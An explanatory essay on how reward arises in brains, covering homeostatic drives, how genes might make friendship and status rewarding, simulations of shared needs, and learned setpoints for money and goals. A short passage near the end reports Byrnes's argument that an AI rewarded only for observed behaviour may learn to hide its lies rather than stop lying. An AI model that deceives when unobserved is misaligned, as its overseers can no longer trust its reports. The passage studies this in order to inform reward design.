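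Biologists have found that animals compromise in characteristic ways when their only food has the wrong balance of nutrients. Suppose an animal needs 10 units each of two nutrients, red and blue, and its food contains twice as much red as blue. Some animals would stop at 12 units of red and 6 of blue, which is as close as they can get to 10 of each. Others would stop at about 13.3 and 6.7, where the excess of red equals the shortage of blue. Others would eat until they had 10 units of one nutrient, regardless of how much they got of the other.

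Yoshida and colleagues reproduced all three patterns in simulated animals by changing only the metabolism, not the reward function. If each nutrient was used up separately, the animals got as close as possible to the ideal. If a surplus of one nutrient could make up for a shortage of the other, the excess of one came to equal the shortage of the other. If the body discarded any deviation in one nutrient, the animals ignored it.

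This suggests that species could choose different foods because their bodies differ, without each needing its own reward function. But not everything in the simulation comes from bodily needs, because the researchers also specified that the animal should stay upright. Other recent models apply the same equations more widely. *Heterogeneous appetite patterns in depression* uses them to study why some depressed people eat more and others less, and *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) gives agents access to a partner's internal state as well as their own.

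### Expected states instead of rewards

Active inference, a theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, does without a separate reward signal. It holds that an animal acts to avoid states that would be surprising for the kind of creature it is. Surprise has a technical meaning here:

$$\text{surprise} = -\ln p(H)$$

A state *H* is more surprising the less probable it is under the animal's model of itself and its world. For a human, a body temperature of 30°C is less probable than 37°C, and so more surprising. Keramati and Gutkin propose that their drive, *D*, is equivalent to surprise if the probability of a state falls as *e*<sup>−*D*</sup>. A state with a drive of 5 would then be about 148 times less probable than the setpoint, and reducing the drive would be the same as reducing surprise.

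A common objection is that the best way to avoid surprise would be to stay in a dark room forever. *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, a 2026 review of the book of that name, quotes a recent version from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. The reply is that surprise depends on the animal's model. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* explains that this model includes prior beliefs, some of them innate, that make dehydration and low blood sugar improbable. A person who stayed in the dark room would soon be thirsty, which is surprising to a creature that expects to be hydrated.

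The reply deals with the objection, but by building the animal's needs into its expectations. An animal that expected to starve would find eating surprising. Active inference can therefore do without a reward signal, but something must still determine which states an animal expects, just as something must determine the setpoints in drive reduction.

### Where do the setpoints come from?

Keramati and Gutkin suggest that evolution determined the setpoints and the exponents in the drive equation. This is very plausible for variables such as temperature and sodium, because animals whose bodies defended the wrong levels would have died. It also makes the theory less circular than defining reward by behaviour. Physiologists can measure how well an animal's organs work at different temperatures, and can often find the level the body defends by observing reflexes such as shivering, without first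 knowing what the animal finds rewarding.

Body weight is a less clear case. According to settling-point theories, weight may stay constant because several processes balance each other, even if the body has no target weight. For example, a heavier animal uses more energy, so on a fixed diet it will gain weight only until it uses as much energy as it eats. Keramati and Gutkin reply that such a system can be described mathematically as if it had a setpoint. That is true, but the same description fits a lake that settles at a steady level, which involves no reward. Drive reduction can produce a reward signal only if the nervous system detects the deviation from the setpoint, or something closely related to it, and uses changes in that signal to guide learning.

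Setpoints can also move, as they do in a fever. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that a setpoint that adapts to experience might help explain drug tolerance and obesity. Movable setpoints make the theory more realistic, but if a theorist can move the setpoint whenever an animal does something unexpected, drive reduction becomes as flexible as an unrestricted reward function.

Even if the setpoints are fixed, evolution must also provide sensors for the animal's internal state and some initial estimate of what different tastes will do to its body. The innate wiring for sweetness is therefore still necessary, since it supplies one such estimate for the equation. The theory adds a rule for adjusting the reward to the body's condition and for comparing different needs.

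The rule also covers only things that the body regulates. Keramati and Gutkin acknowledge that survival is a means to reproduction, and that parents sometimes sacrifice their own stability for their young. They consider extending the theory to social rewards and novelty a key challenge. These rewards don't obviously correspond to a bodily quantity like the level of sodium in the blood.

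## How could genes make friendship or status rewarding?

People give up food, sleep and money to help a friend or win strangers' respect. Genes can make sugar rewarding because the tongue has a receptor for it, but no receptor responds to "my friend is pleased" or "these people respect me". People learn these concepts after birth, from sights and sounds that vary from person to person, and the neurons that represent them probably vary too.

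Friendship and status might be learned rewards, like money. Friends share food and protect each other, so a child might come to value them for what they bring. Steven Byrnes, a researcher at the Astera Institute who studies the brain with AI safety in mind, doubts that learning fully explains their value. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (2022), he points out that children want admiration from a very early age, even when it brings them nothing else. He would be more pleased to hear that Tom Hanks secretly thought well of him than that an obscure official did, even if the official could do more to advance his goals. The desire for admiration also varies a lot in strength between people, as hunger does, and some psychopaths seem to lack it. This evidence isn't conclusive, because children depend on adults' goodwill from birth and have plenty of time to learn its value. But if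 approval is even partly a primary reward, the critic must have some way to detect it.

### Can genes find a concept in the brain?

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022) that genes cannot connect reward directly to most learned concepts. A circuit that genes build needs an input in a predictable place. The nerve cells leaving the eye are in a predictable place, so genes could attach a crude detector for cute faces to them and have it trigger reward. But abstract concepts probably form in the cortex, and Turner thinks its connections start out largely random. If so, genes can't specify a circuit that becomes active whenever somebody thinks about death, their family or a person of higher status.

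Concepts might still form in roughly the same positions relative to each other in everyone, in which case genes could specify a circuit that finds a concept by its position. Turner replies that the cortex develops a very different arrangement in people blind from birth. A circuit that relied on the usual position of "person" would miss the concept in their brains, and they would lose whatever concern for others the circuit was supposed to produce. One reader objected that nobody knows how the brain's layout relates to its concepts, so the rearrangement might not matter.

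Turner's personal estimate of the chance that genes have access to several interesting concepts was under 4%, rose to 8% after a discussion, and then fell to 3%. The last change came partly from a criticism that the psychologist Daniel Lehrman made of early research on instinct in the 1950s. Konrad Lorenz had called a chick's pecking innate, but other research traced it to movements the chick had made inside the egg. Lehrman concluded that calling a behaviour innate adds nothing to our understanding of how it develops.

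Genes couldn't hold a full list of what people want. A comment on *The heritability of human values* compares about 25,000 genes with about 100 trillion connections in the brain. Its guess is that describing the innate reward circuits would take thousands of lines of computer code, while describing everything one adult likes would take millions or billions.

### Ways round the problem

Readers of Turner's essay suggested several ways genes might still attach rewards to learned concepts. One is that a crude innate detector could train a better one. For example, a newly hatched chick could have a circuit that responds to any large object moving nearby. That object is almost always a parent, so the chick's brain could learn what the parent looks like and rely on the learned detector from then on.

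Genes could also make friendship or status rewarding through older circuits that control bodily reactions. Circuits for hunger, fear and mating existed long before the cortex, which learns to predict the signals they produce. For example, thinking about a dangerous-looking person with a weapon can set off a bodily fear reaction. On this view, the concept becomes linked to the old circuit as the cortex learns, so genes don't have to specify where the concept is stored in the brain.

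Genes might also specify a concept by example. If they could encode ten rough pictures of trees, the adult brain could find the neuron that responded most strongly to all ten. The same method might identify death as what follows serious illness and resembles dreamless sleep. Or people might inherit a coarse model of the world that already includes other people, and refine it as they learn. Reward could then depend on the coarse concepts in that model.

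Turner accepts that genes use sensory cues, and he later agreed that the essay should have discussed the older bodily circuits. But he asked for evidence that those circuits give genes access to abstract concepts. Pointing by example looks the least likely of these routes. Another commenter noted that adults often have to tell children that death is bad and isn't just a long sleep, which would be odd if genes had already attached fear to the concept.

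Much of the disagreement is about the word "directly". Turner doesn't deny that genes influence what people care about, and he would call some of the suggested routes indirect. If he is right about the cortex, his argument rules out a prewired connection between a concept and the critic, but not one that the brain learns with help from innate cues.

### Two systems and a trained predictor

Byrnes gives the most detailed proposal for how the brain could learn such a connection. He divides the brain into a "learning subsystem", which includes the cortex, striatum and amygdala, and a "steering subsystem", mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. The learning subsystem builds concepts and plans from experience. The steering subsystem contains circuits that genes specify, and one of its functions is to act as the critic. The taste experiments in mice don't fully fit this division, because the apparently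 innate pathways for sweet and bitter run through the cortex and amygdala, which Byrnes puts in the learning subsystem.

The steering subsystem has no access to concepts such as "spider" or "insult". It can use only crude sensory cues, signals from the body, and the output of what Byrnes calls short-term predictors. Genes fix where a predictor's output goes, and experience determines which concepts activate the predictor, so genes don't have to specify where a concept will form.

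In a fear of spiders, for example, a brainstem circuit responds to small scuttling shapes and triggers alarm. It also draws the person's attention to the spider, so that a predictor links the alarm to spiders rather than to whatever else the person was thinking about. With practice, the predictor can trigger the alarm by itself, such as when somebody says there is a spider behind the sofa.

Byrnes argues in *Reward Function Design* (2025) that learned value could not do this job for long. Suppose only a visible spider produced a negative reward signal. A person could then stop the signal by closing their eyes, and would gradually learn that a spider out of sight is harmless. In his scheme the prediction feeds into the critic, so the thought of a hidden spider produces a real negative reward signal, and the person keeps avoiding it.

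The critic may also need to send different reward signals to different parts of the brain. Byrnes's example is a young bird learning to sing. Suppose that an innate circuit grades the bird's song from 0 to 1. The part of the brain that controls the song should get more reward for a better one. But the part that decides between practising and looking for food needs the opposite, because a bad singer has more to gain from practice. With invented numbers, the two signals might be:

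| Quality of the song | Reward signal for controlling the song | Reward signal for choosing to practise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

If both parts received the signal in the middle column, a poor singer would find practice unrewarding and might give up. If both received the signal in the right-hand column, the bird would learn to sing badly. Byrnes says songbirds do use separate signals, and cites a 2011 paper by Fee and Goldberg. The bird behaves as if it wanted to become a good singer, although its critic needs only to grade sounds and has no concept of being a good singer.

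### From faces to friendship

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes uses the same components to explain why other people's feelings matter to us. Suppose that Anna sees her friend Zoe crying:

1. Innate detectors in Anna's brainstem respond to crude signs of a person, such as a face or a voice. They switch on a signal that Byrnes calls "thinking of a conspecific", meaning a member of the same species. Predictors can later switch it on when Anna only thinks about Zoe.
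2. The signal draws Anna's attention to Zoe and, for a fraction of a second, away from the feelings in her own body.
3. The part of Anna's cortex that represents feelings settles on whatever fits Zoe, in this case distress.
4. A predictor that learned to recognise distress from Anna's own experience now responds to Zoe's.
5. Because the "conspecific" signal is on, the steering subsystem treats the distress as Zoe's and computes a reward signal from it.

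The predictor has to stop learning during the fourth step. Otherwise it would gradually stop responding, because Anna feels no distress of her own when Zoe cries. Byrnes therefore proposes that it learns only while Anna is paying attention to her own body.

The sign of the reward depends on whether Anna's brain has classed Zoe as a friend or an enemy:

| | Zoe seems pleased | Zoe seems distressed |
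|---|---|---|
| Zoe is a friend | Positive reward | Negative reward |
| Zoe is an enemy | Negative reward | Positive reward |

The top row produces compassion, and the bottom row produces spite. Anna's arousal, which reflects how much seems to be at stake, makes the reward larger or smaller. Ordinary rewards could help determine who counts as a friend. For example, if Zoe gives Anna food when Anna is hungry, Anna may start to see Zoe as a friend.

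Byrnes thinks the same circuit makes approval rewarding. It responds most strongly when somebody makes eye contact with Anna or calls her name, and at those moments the other person is usually thinking about her. If Zoe looks pleased just then, she is probably pleased with Anna. Anna's brain therefore learns to seek situations where people are pleased with her, without needing a separate detector for respect. *Social drives 2* (2025) extends this to pride. Anna can get a faint version of the reward by imagining how she looks to people she admires, and Byrnes suspects many people do this thousands of times a day.

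Byrnes is confident about the innate detectors and the predictors, and fairly confident about the role of attention. He describes the circuit for compassion and approval as speculative and "oversimplified at best", and the latest version of the theory, *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), is still subtitled "a sketch". Nobody has found the neurons that would class people as friends or enemies, though he guesses they are in the hypothalamus. His views have also changed quickly. He used to think people want approval mainly from those they admire, and now thinks this desire depends more on how important an encounter feels. In June 2026 he advised readers not to bother with *Valence & Liking / Admiring*, one of his earlier accounts.

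Experiments with rats are compatible with the theory but do little to confirm it. Byrnes cites two. In one, rats chose the arm of a maze that helped another rat, and in the other, they freed a trapped rat only if they were friendly towards it. As he notes, a simpler mechanism could explain such results. Rats might squeak in a particular way when happy, and other rats might find the sound rewarding.

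### Do people want status itself?

*Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status* presents status as a counterexample to the idea that evolution can attach reward only to things the senses can detect fairly directly. People plan for decades to win prestige, and its markers range from military success to academic citations. They seek it even on internet forums where they can't see each other's faces. The essay contrasts this with heterosexual men's attraction to particular physical features, which persists after a man learns that a woman is infertile.

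Byrnes replied that the reward starts when people meet in person, where faces and voices can be detected, and that predictors then extend it to similar situations online. The method works for some social concepts because "I am happy" and "you are happy" both involve happiness, which the steering subsystem can recognise when Anna herself is happy. It would not work for a concept like reproductive success.

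Status may also not be a single target. "Status" may just be a name for whatever people ended up pursuing. One commenter said that learning that grooming is a mark of status in some primates didn't make him seek out being groomed.

The desire for approval doesn't easily explain why people punish others for breaking harmless rules, such as rules about clothes. Punishing a badly dressed person wins approval only if onlookers already see punishment as a sign of loyalty to the rule, so something else must have started the practice. Byrnes suggests that it began with quarrels over ordinary interests, such as when two sisters want different dinners. Once people had learned that anger shows what someone cares about, they could use anger to win approval.

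### Imprinting and touch

Filial imprinting is a simpler case of an innate cue training a learned preference. A gosling becomes attached to a conspicuous object it sees between about 13 and 16 hours after hatching, and then follows it around. The object is nearly always its mother, but goslings without a mother have imprinted on other animals, boots and boxes.

In Byrnes's account, a crude visual circuit detects something roughly mother-like and trains a predictor to recognise the particular object the gosling is looking at. After the critical period the predictor stops learning, and its output makes being near that object rewarding. This would explain why the gosling accepts a boot at first and why it later follows only that boot. If so, damage to the predictor should remove the attachment to the particular object but leave a rough attraction to mother-like things. Byrnes offers this as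 an exercise and says he hasn't read enough of the research to know whether it is correct.

Imprinting shows that genes can make an individual rewarding without specifying what that individual looks like. It is weaker evidence that genes can make abstract concepts rewarding because, as Turner points out, imprinting starts from something the eye can detect. A gosling can imprint on a boot without knowing what a mother is.

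Genes could make touch rewarding with even less machinery, because touch has its own receptors. Human skin contains C-tactile fibres, which are nerve fibres that respond to gentle stroking. Byrnes groups their signals with pain and temperature, as information about the state of the body. Genes could connect these fibres to the critic much as they connect sweet receptors. Contact also brings warmth, so a cold animal may enjoy huddling for the same reason a chilled person enjoys warm water. An infant could therefore find a caregiver's company rewarding before it had any concept of a caregiver, and later learn to value that particular person.

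This is a plausible start for affection, but a skin receptor can't detect who is doing the stroking. The same touch may be pleasant from a partner and unpleasant from a stranger. The critic must combine the touch with information about the other person, which again requires a link to something learned.

### When one agent's need becomes another's

*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, by Naoto Yoshida and Kingson Man, tested what happens when an agent's reward function includes another agent's need. Their simplest simulation imitates an experiment in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent, the possessor, has the food. At each step it either eats or passes food to a partner that can't get any for itself. Each agent's energy is either high or low. Without food, high energy becomes low with a probability of 0.1 per step, and the run ends if either agent stays low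 for ten steps in a row.

Reward is the fall in drive, as in homeostatic reinforcement learning. Low energy gives a drive of about 3 and high energy a drive close to 0, a difference of 2.94. In the coupled version, the possessor's drive includes half of its partner's:

$$D = D_{\text{possessor}} + 0.5\,D_{\text{partner}}$$

Suppose the possessor's energy is high and its partner's is low. Passing food reduces the coupled drive by 0.5 × 2.94 = 1.47. It also carries a 0.1 chance that the possessor's own energy will drop, which lowers the expected reward by 0.29, to 1.18. Eating changes nothing, so its reward is 0. Without the coupling, the expected reward for passing would be −0.29, and the possessor would do better to eat.

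Yoshida and Man compared four versions, with 20 runs of each:

| Energy the possessor could observe | Partner's drive included? | What the possessor learned |
|---|---|---|
| Its own | No | Rarely to pass food |
| Its own and its partner's | No | Rarely to pass food |
| Its own | Yes | To pass food often, whether or not the partner needed it |
| Its own and its partner's | Yes | To pass food more selectively, when the partner's energy was low |

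So knowing about the partner's need didn't produce helping unless the need also affected the possessor's reward. In the food-sharing world, this follows from how reward was calculated. The result was less predictable in a larger world, where both agents could move and either might have an accident that left it immobile until the other brought food. A selfish agent had some reason to keep its rescuer alive, yet only coupled agents learned to help. But accidents happened only about once in 2,000 steps, and a reward 100 steps away counted for about a third of its full value, so a future rescue was worth very little to a selfish agent.

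In those experiments, the possessor could observe its partner's energy directly. Real animals have to infer each other's needs, so the researchers gave each agent an outward "expression", five numbers that depended on its energy in the same way for both agents. The possessor learned a decoder that estimated its own energy from its own expression, then applied that decoder to its partner's expression.

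In a world where the possessor had to carry food along a row of five positions, runs lasted about 350 steps when it could infer its partner's need but did not share it. When it could both infer and share the need, runs lasted about 2,600 to 2,800 steps. With an untrained decoder, they lasted between 1,100 and 1,200 steps, with large differences between runs. The untrained decoder still helped somewhat, which the researchers had not expected and could not fully explain.

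The decoder resembles the most speculative part of Byrnes's theory, in which a predictor learns from one's own feelings and then responds to somebody else's. The simulations show that this can work when two agents express their needs in the same way, but not that brains do it or that evolution would produce the coupling. Yoshida and Man chose the weight of 0.5 themselves, and their program kept the partner's expression separate from the possessor's, which the "conspecific" signal does in Byrnes's theory. Researchers could let the weight evolve, as others have done with rewards for food and fear of predators.

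### What AI designers hope to learn

Turner and Byrnes care about these questions because someone who trains an AI system also has to specify rewards before knowing how the system will represent the world. Turner hopes designers can copy the indirect ways genes guide human values. Byrnes argues that if rewards depend only on visible behaviour, the system is penalised only for lies that are detected, so it may learn only to avoid getting caught. He thinks human social rewards partly escape this problem because the critic also receives information about what the person is thinking. Skeptics of the analogy point out that evolution had countless attempts and could continue despite many failures, such as people who care little about others. A more capable AI might also form concepts so unlike human ones that cues chosen in advance would no longer pick out the right things. Even the apparent success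 with status may not reassure designers much, because evolution had no target, whereas designers need to choose what the system will care about.

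## Can people learn setpoints for money, work or morality?

Genes may be unable to locate the concept of a salary or a good reputation in the brain, but people could still learn to find these things rewarding. To explain how, Juechems and Summerfield extend homeostatic reinforcement learning beyond the body. They propose that, just as the body has a setpoint for temperature, people learn cognitive setpoints, or desired states, for things such as financial stability, moral worth and professional status. In their account, the brain compares a person's current state with the desired one, and the reward signal is a by-product of working out whether the gap has shrunk. Genes would then have to provide only a general ability to adopt desired states and measure progress towards them, not a separate reward for each.

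### What changes when setpoints are learned

Since no sensor detects financial stability, a person has to learn which events change it and by how much. Juechems and Summerfield write this as

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1}A + X_t U$$

Here θ is the person's internal state, with one number for each dimension, and *X* is what the person has just chosen or received. *A* describes how the state changes when nothing happens, and the matrix *U* converts *X* into changes in the state. A toddler's *U*, for example, has no entry connecting a payslip to anything that matters to the toddler. People have to learn these connections, so Juechems and Summerfield suggest that people can also be unsure of their own state, including whether they are hungry, tired or happy.

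*A* allows a state to decay. Thirst grows if a person doesn't drink, and credit card debt grows if they don't repay it. Suppose someone with a fitness level of 6 wants to reach 10, but loses a tenth of their current fitness every week. If a week's training adds 1, they end the week at 6.4, so their distance from the goal falls from 4 to 3.6 and the reward is 0.4. If they skip training, they fall to 5.4 and the reward is −0.6. In this theory, doing nothing can therefore be punishing. *A* can also make a state persist, which might explain why a bad mood outlasts its cause.

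The proposal also explains something that ordinary learning theory can only record, which is why a hamburger appeals less to a nervous student or a committed vegetarian. Suppose that three people are each 4 units short of food, and a hamburger supplies 3. The student is also 6 units away from feeling calm, and eating meat would put the vegetarian 5 units below her moral setpoint. With straight-line distance, the rewards are:

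| Person | Distance before eating | Distance after eating | Reward signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm, no objection to meat | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Nervous about an exam | 7.21 | 6.08 | 1.13 |
| Vegetarian by conviction | 4 | 5.10 | −1.10 |

The hamburger is less rewarding for the student because hunger is now a smaller part of the student's problems, and eating it leaves the vegetarian worse off overall.

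This is a real gain, but it depends on numbers that nobody knows how to measure. Shivering can reveal the setpoint for temperature, but nothing obvious reveals one for moral worth. And if theorists can add a new dimension after every surprising choice, the theory becomes as flexible as one that lets them move setpoints freely.

### A student chooses law

Juechems and Summerfield's main example is a high school student choosing a career. In the version of reinforcement learning that plans ahead, she would have to imagine many possible futures and pick the one with the most reward. Even with only three options at each of 20 decisions, there are about 3.5 billion sequences, too many to compare. Juechems and Summerfield think she is more likely to choose a goal first, such as becoming a lawyer, and then do whatever brings her closer to it. To get into law school she needs good exam results, which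 affects whether she goes out with her friends tonight.

They suggest that this kind of thinking could have grown out of a much older way of navigating. According to a prominent theory, honey bees and desert ants memorise the view from their home, then return by moving so that what they see matches the memory more and more closely. An insect doing this needs no reward along the way, because it can compare its current view directly with the remembered one.

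A student can't see how far she is from being a lawyer the way an insect can see how far it is from home. A useful measure of that distance would have to reflect how likely her present situation is to lead to a legal career, which is very close to what learning theory calls value. A learner that received a reward of 1 for becoming a lawyer and 0 for everything else would gradually come to value good exam results, because they make a legal career more likely. The two theories may therefore differ less in how the student proceeds than in where the reward of 1 comes from. A poor measure of distance could also mislead her. If she judged her progress only by grades, she might become excellent at exams and neglect everything else a lawyer needs, like a chess program that captures pieces but loses the game.

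Juechems and Summerfield acknowledge that a full theory would have to explain how people learn which states bring a goal closer. They point to an earlier model from O'Reilly and colleagues' *Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain* (2014), which separates the reward for reaching a goal from a learned estimate of how useful each state is for getting there. The model is attractive partly because it includes some familiar emotions. In it, satisfaction comes from completing a goal, frustration from meeting an obstacle and disappointment from giving up.

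Juechems and Summerfield don't claim that every decision works this way. They accept that liking alone drives some behaviour, and that people also repeat whatever has worked before. For example, people buy shoes on impulse, keep eating dessert when they are full, and stay at a party after they have done their social duty. These exceptions are sensible, but the theory doesn't predict when they will occur.

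### Do taxi drivers stop at a target?

Money is a difficult case for setpoints. Many people who get richer go on wanting more, but if wealth has a setpoint, extra money should stop being rewarding once a person reaches it. Sripada's account of attachment explains the continued wanting more easily. A fan attached to a football team can enjoy every win, however many the team already has.

The best-known evidence Juechems and Summerfield cite that people can learn such setpoints comes from New York taxi drivers. In 1997 Colin Camerer, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and Richard Thaler analysed the trip records of drivers who could choose when to end a shift and whose hourly earnings varied from day to day. Someone trying to earn the most for the least work should drive longer on good days and go home early on bad ones. In two of the three samples, drivers did the opposite. Among inexperienced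 drivers, earning 10% more per hour went with working roughly 10% fewer hours, as one would expect if they stopped at a fixed daily income.

A daily income target costs a driver money. If he wants $150 a day, he works 10 hours when he earns $15 an hour and 7.5 hours when he earns $20, making $300 in 17.5 hours. If he worked 5.5 hours on the bad day and 12 on the good one, he would earn $322.50 in the same time.

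The economist Henry Farber has disputed this interpretation since 2005, partly because of how researchers calculate hourly earnings. They divide a day's income by the hours worked, so a record that overstates the hours also understates the hourly earnings. Such errors can make long days look badly paid even if drivers have no targets. Camerer and his colleagues had tried to correct for this, but Farber instead examined whether each driver stopped or continued after each fare. In his data, the decision to stop depended mainly on how long the driver had been working, and only weakly, if at all, on how much he had earned. In a 2008 paper, Farber allowed each driver to have an income target that could change from day to day. The estimated targets varied a great deal, and most shifts ended before the driver reached the target.

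In *Why You Can't Find a Taxi in the Rain* (2015), Farber analyzed records of every taxi trip in New York from 2009 to 2013. Drivers generally worked more when they could earn more, even when the opportunity was unexpected. A few behaved like target earners. But new drivers who responded less to higher earnings were more likely to leave the job, and those who stayed learned to work more on days when they could earn more.

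Targets may still have some influence. In 2011 Vincent Crawford and Juanjuan Meng reanalysed Farber's earlier data and found that a model in which drivers had targets for hours as well as income fit better. In 2021 Neil Thakral and Linh Tô reported that drivers were more likely to stop after earning extra money late in a shift, while extra money earned earlier had much less effect. They suggest that a driver's target rises in response to extra earnings, but only after a delay.

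Juechems and Summerfield cite only the 1997 paper, and later work leaves it as weak support for a fixed "wealth setpoint". If Thakral and Tô are right, the drivers do respond to a desired income, but that income moves within a few hours. A body temperature setpoint that moved so readily would be of little use. A daily target may also be just a rule of thumb for when to go home, which drivers drop when they notice that it costs them money.

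Mental accounting is another sign that people don't treat all money alike. They set aside separate sums for purposes such as rent and entertainment. If one account has an unexpected surplus, they tend to spend it freely instead of moving it to where they need it more. Juechems and Summerfield take this as evidence that people assign money to different dimensions before spending it. It fits their theory, but people may also keep separate accounts to control their spending.

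### Brain signals for winnings and targets

If the brain computes a distance to a goal, it has to represent both the present state and the desired one. Researchers have looked for these signals with functional MRI, which measures changes in blood oxygen that follow changes in neural activity. They have repeatedly reported related activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which is low down behind the forehead, and the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, which is higher up and further back. Both regions are on the inner surface of the frontal lobes.

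In *Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Encodes a Latent Estimate of Cumulative Reward* (Juechems, Balaguer and colleagues, 2017), volunteers accepted or rejected a series of gambles for money. The series was divided into episodes, each marked by a visual cue that had no bearing on the gambles. Volunteers could earn the most by judging each gamble by itself. Still, activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex tracked how much they had won so far in the episode, although they weren't shown the running total or paid to remember it. Volunteers also became more cautious as their winnings grew.

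The total was irrelevant to the task, so this is good evidence that people keep track of an accumulated resource even when they don't need to. It is weaker evidence for a setpoint, since people could add up their winnings without wanting any particular amount. Juechems and colleagues suggest that people evolved to reduce the variation in their results, which would keep their resources above the minimum needed to survive. But that minimum needn't be the amount people aim for.

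Tsetsos, Wyart and colleagues (2014), in *Neural mechanisms of economic commitment in the human medial prefrontal cortex*, studied choices that kept earning or losing money over time, as buying a house does. Activity in the front of the medial prefrontal cortex reflected how good a prospect was only when people put off accepting or rejecting it. Juechems and Summerfield also report that activity in the ventromedial region tracked the expected value of everything a volunteer had accumulated. Like the gambling results, these findings are consistent with a brain that keeps a running total, whether or not it compares that total with a goal.

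Kolling, Wittmann and Rushworth (2014), in *Multiple Neural Mechanisms of Decision Making and Their Competition*, added an explicit target. They based the task on the problem of a bird at dusk that needs a certain amount of energy to survive a cold night. If small, reliable meals can't provide enough, the bird does better to gamble on a large one. Eighteen people each played 24 blocks of eight choices between a safer option and a riskier one that could pay more. They kept a block's points only if they reached its target. The researchers calculated how much pressure a player was under to take risks:

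$$\text{risk pressure} = \frac{\text{target} - \text{points already earned}}{\text{choices remaining}}$$

Suppose the target is 400 and a player has 160 points with three choices left, so the risk pressure is 80. A safer option pays 60 points with a probability of 0.8, and a riskier one pays 120 with a probability of 0.35. The safer option is worth more on average, 48 points against 42. But three successes with it would bring the player only to 340, while two successes with the riskier one would reach the target exactly.

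The players preferred safer options overall but took more risks as the pressure rose, even when the options were the same. As risk pressure rose, activity in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex increased when players chose the safer option and decreased when they chose the riskier one. A region that represented only the remaining distance would not show this reversal. The cingulate region also responded to progress through the block, the expected winnings and the choice of a riskier option. Kolling and colleagues relate its activity to the need to switch away from the players' usual safer choice.

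Other evidence connects this region with goals more generally. Juechems and Summerfield cite a study in which people planned journeys on an imaginary underground railway, and activity in the region reflected how many changes of line remained before their destination. In monkeys, some of its neurons fire increasingly strongly over a series of actions that leads to a reward, and damage there makes animals less persistent. These findings suggest that the region helps keep behaviour directed at a goal, but they don't establish that each step towards the goal produces a reward signal.

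### Lions and elephants

Juechems and Summerfield's own test of competing goals came in 2019. Working with other colleagues, they asked volunteers in a scanner to stock a virtual zoo. On each turn, a volunteer could take either the lions or the elephants on offer, and the payoff was equal to the smaller of the two tallies. For someone with 2 lions and 6 elephants, the choice might look like this:

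| Choice | New tallies (lions, elephants) | Payoff | Imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before choosing | 2, 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Three more lions | 5, 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Three more elephants | 2, 9 | 2 | 7 |

The three lions raise the payoff from 2 to 5, and the three elephants add nothing. The volunteers' choices depended about equally on which animal they were short of and how many of each were on offer. The thesis *Constructing value in the medial prefrontal cortex* reports that activity in the anterior cingulate cortex reflected the pressure to act on one goal rather than the other. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex reflected how much a choice had reduced the imbalance and did not depend on the total number of animals.

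The theory of competing setpoints predicts these results, but a player who cared only about money would also restore the balance, because doing so increases the payoff. The signal in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex fits both explanations too. Adding three lions to a zoo of 12 lions and 16 elephants reduces the imbalance by 3, just as it does in the smaller zoo, although the final payoff is 15 instead of 5. The payoff also increases by 3 in both zoos, so the signal would be the same in both whether it tracked the reduction in imbalance or the increase in payoff.

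Juechems and Summerfield call the evidence preliminary. They note that lions and elephants were both worth money, which limits what the study can show about goals that have no common measure. The evidence would be stronger if people gave up some of the payoff to restore a balance they weren't paid to restore.

### Is reaching a goal a reward in itself?

In most experiments on choice, researchers ask people to pick the option they like best. The most rewarding option is then also the one that meets the goal, so a brain signal for one looks like a signal for the other. Frömer, Dean Wolf and Shenhav (2019), in *Goal congruency dominates reward value*, separated the two by asking people to pick the best item in some blocks and the worst in others. Volunteers first rated how much they would like to have various products, then chose from sets of four. Thirty people did this at a computer and another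 30 in a scanner.

Volunteers were faster to choose the best product from a set when all the products were attractive, and slower to choose the worst by about the same amount. The result was similar when they knew they would really receive one of the products. Earlier research had also found that people decide faster when all their options are attractive, and many took this as an effect of reward. But if reward were the cause, attractive sets should have sped up both choices.

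Brain activity thought to signal value also depended on the goal. In a network that includes the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the lower striatum, activity reflected how much better the chosen item met the instruction than the rejected ones did, so a bad product counted as a good match when the task was to find the worst. The researchers found no region that tracked how much more rewarding the chosen item was. But activity in the network also rose with the overall attractiveness of the set, as did volunteers' ratings of how much they liked the set, even when the task was to find the worst product.

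Much of the earlier evidence about reward in the human brain may therefore have been about goals. But meeting a goal isn't necessarily a reward. Frömer and colleagues point out that their measure of fit with the goal also indicates how easy a choice is and how confident people feel about it, both of which are pleasant. The experiment didn't test whether people learned from reaching the goal, as they would from a reward signal.

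Samuel McDougle and colleagues tested this in 2022 with choices that led to abstract pictures instead of points. Before each choice, the researchers told volunteers which of two new pictures was the goal. The pictures had no value of their own and changed each time, so none could become a learned reward through repeated pairing. Volunteers still learned to make the choices that tended to produce the goal picture, and the goal pictures set off reward-like responses in brain circuits that involve dopamine.

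This experiment is the clearest evidence that a goal can almost immediately turn an arbitrary outcome into something people learn from as they would from a reward. It doesn't show whether the goal works without an older reward, because the volunteers had agreed to follow instructions and may have enjoyed doing well, as most people have since childhood. Each picture also either matched the goal or didn't, so the experiment couldn't show whether getting halfway to a goal is rewarding, as a theory of distance predicts.

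In 2023 Gaia Molinaro and Anne Collins added a reward for reaching a goal to an ordinary learning model. In simplified form, it is

$$r = (1 - w)\,r_{\text{outcome}} + w\,r_{\text{goal}}$$

The weight *w* sets how much the goal counts. The second term could be 1 if the person got the best outcome available and 0 if not. Suppose *w* is 0.5, and $10 counts as an outcome of 1 and $1 as 0.1. Winning $1 when the alternative was nothing gives 0.05 + 0.5 = 0.55. Winning $1 when $10 was possible gives only 0.05. The model explains why the same dollar can be pleasing in one situation and disappointing in another.

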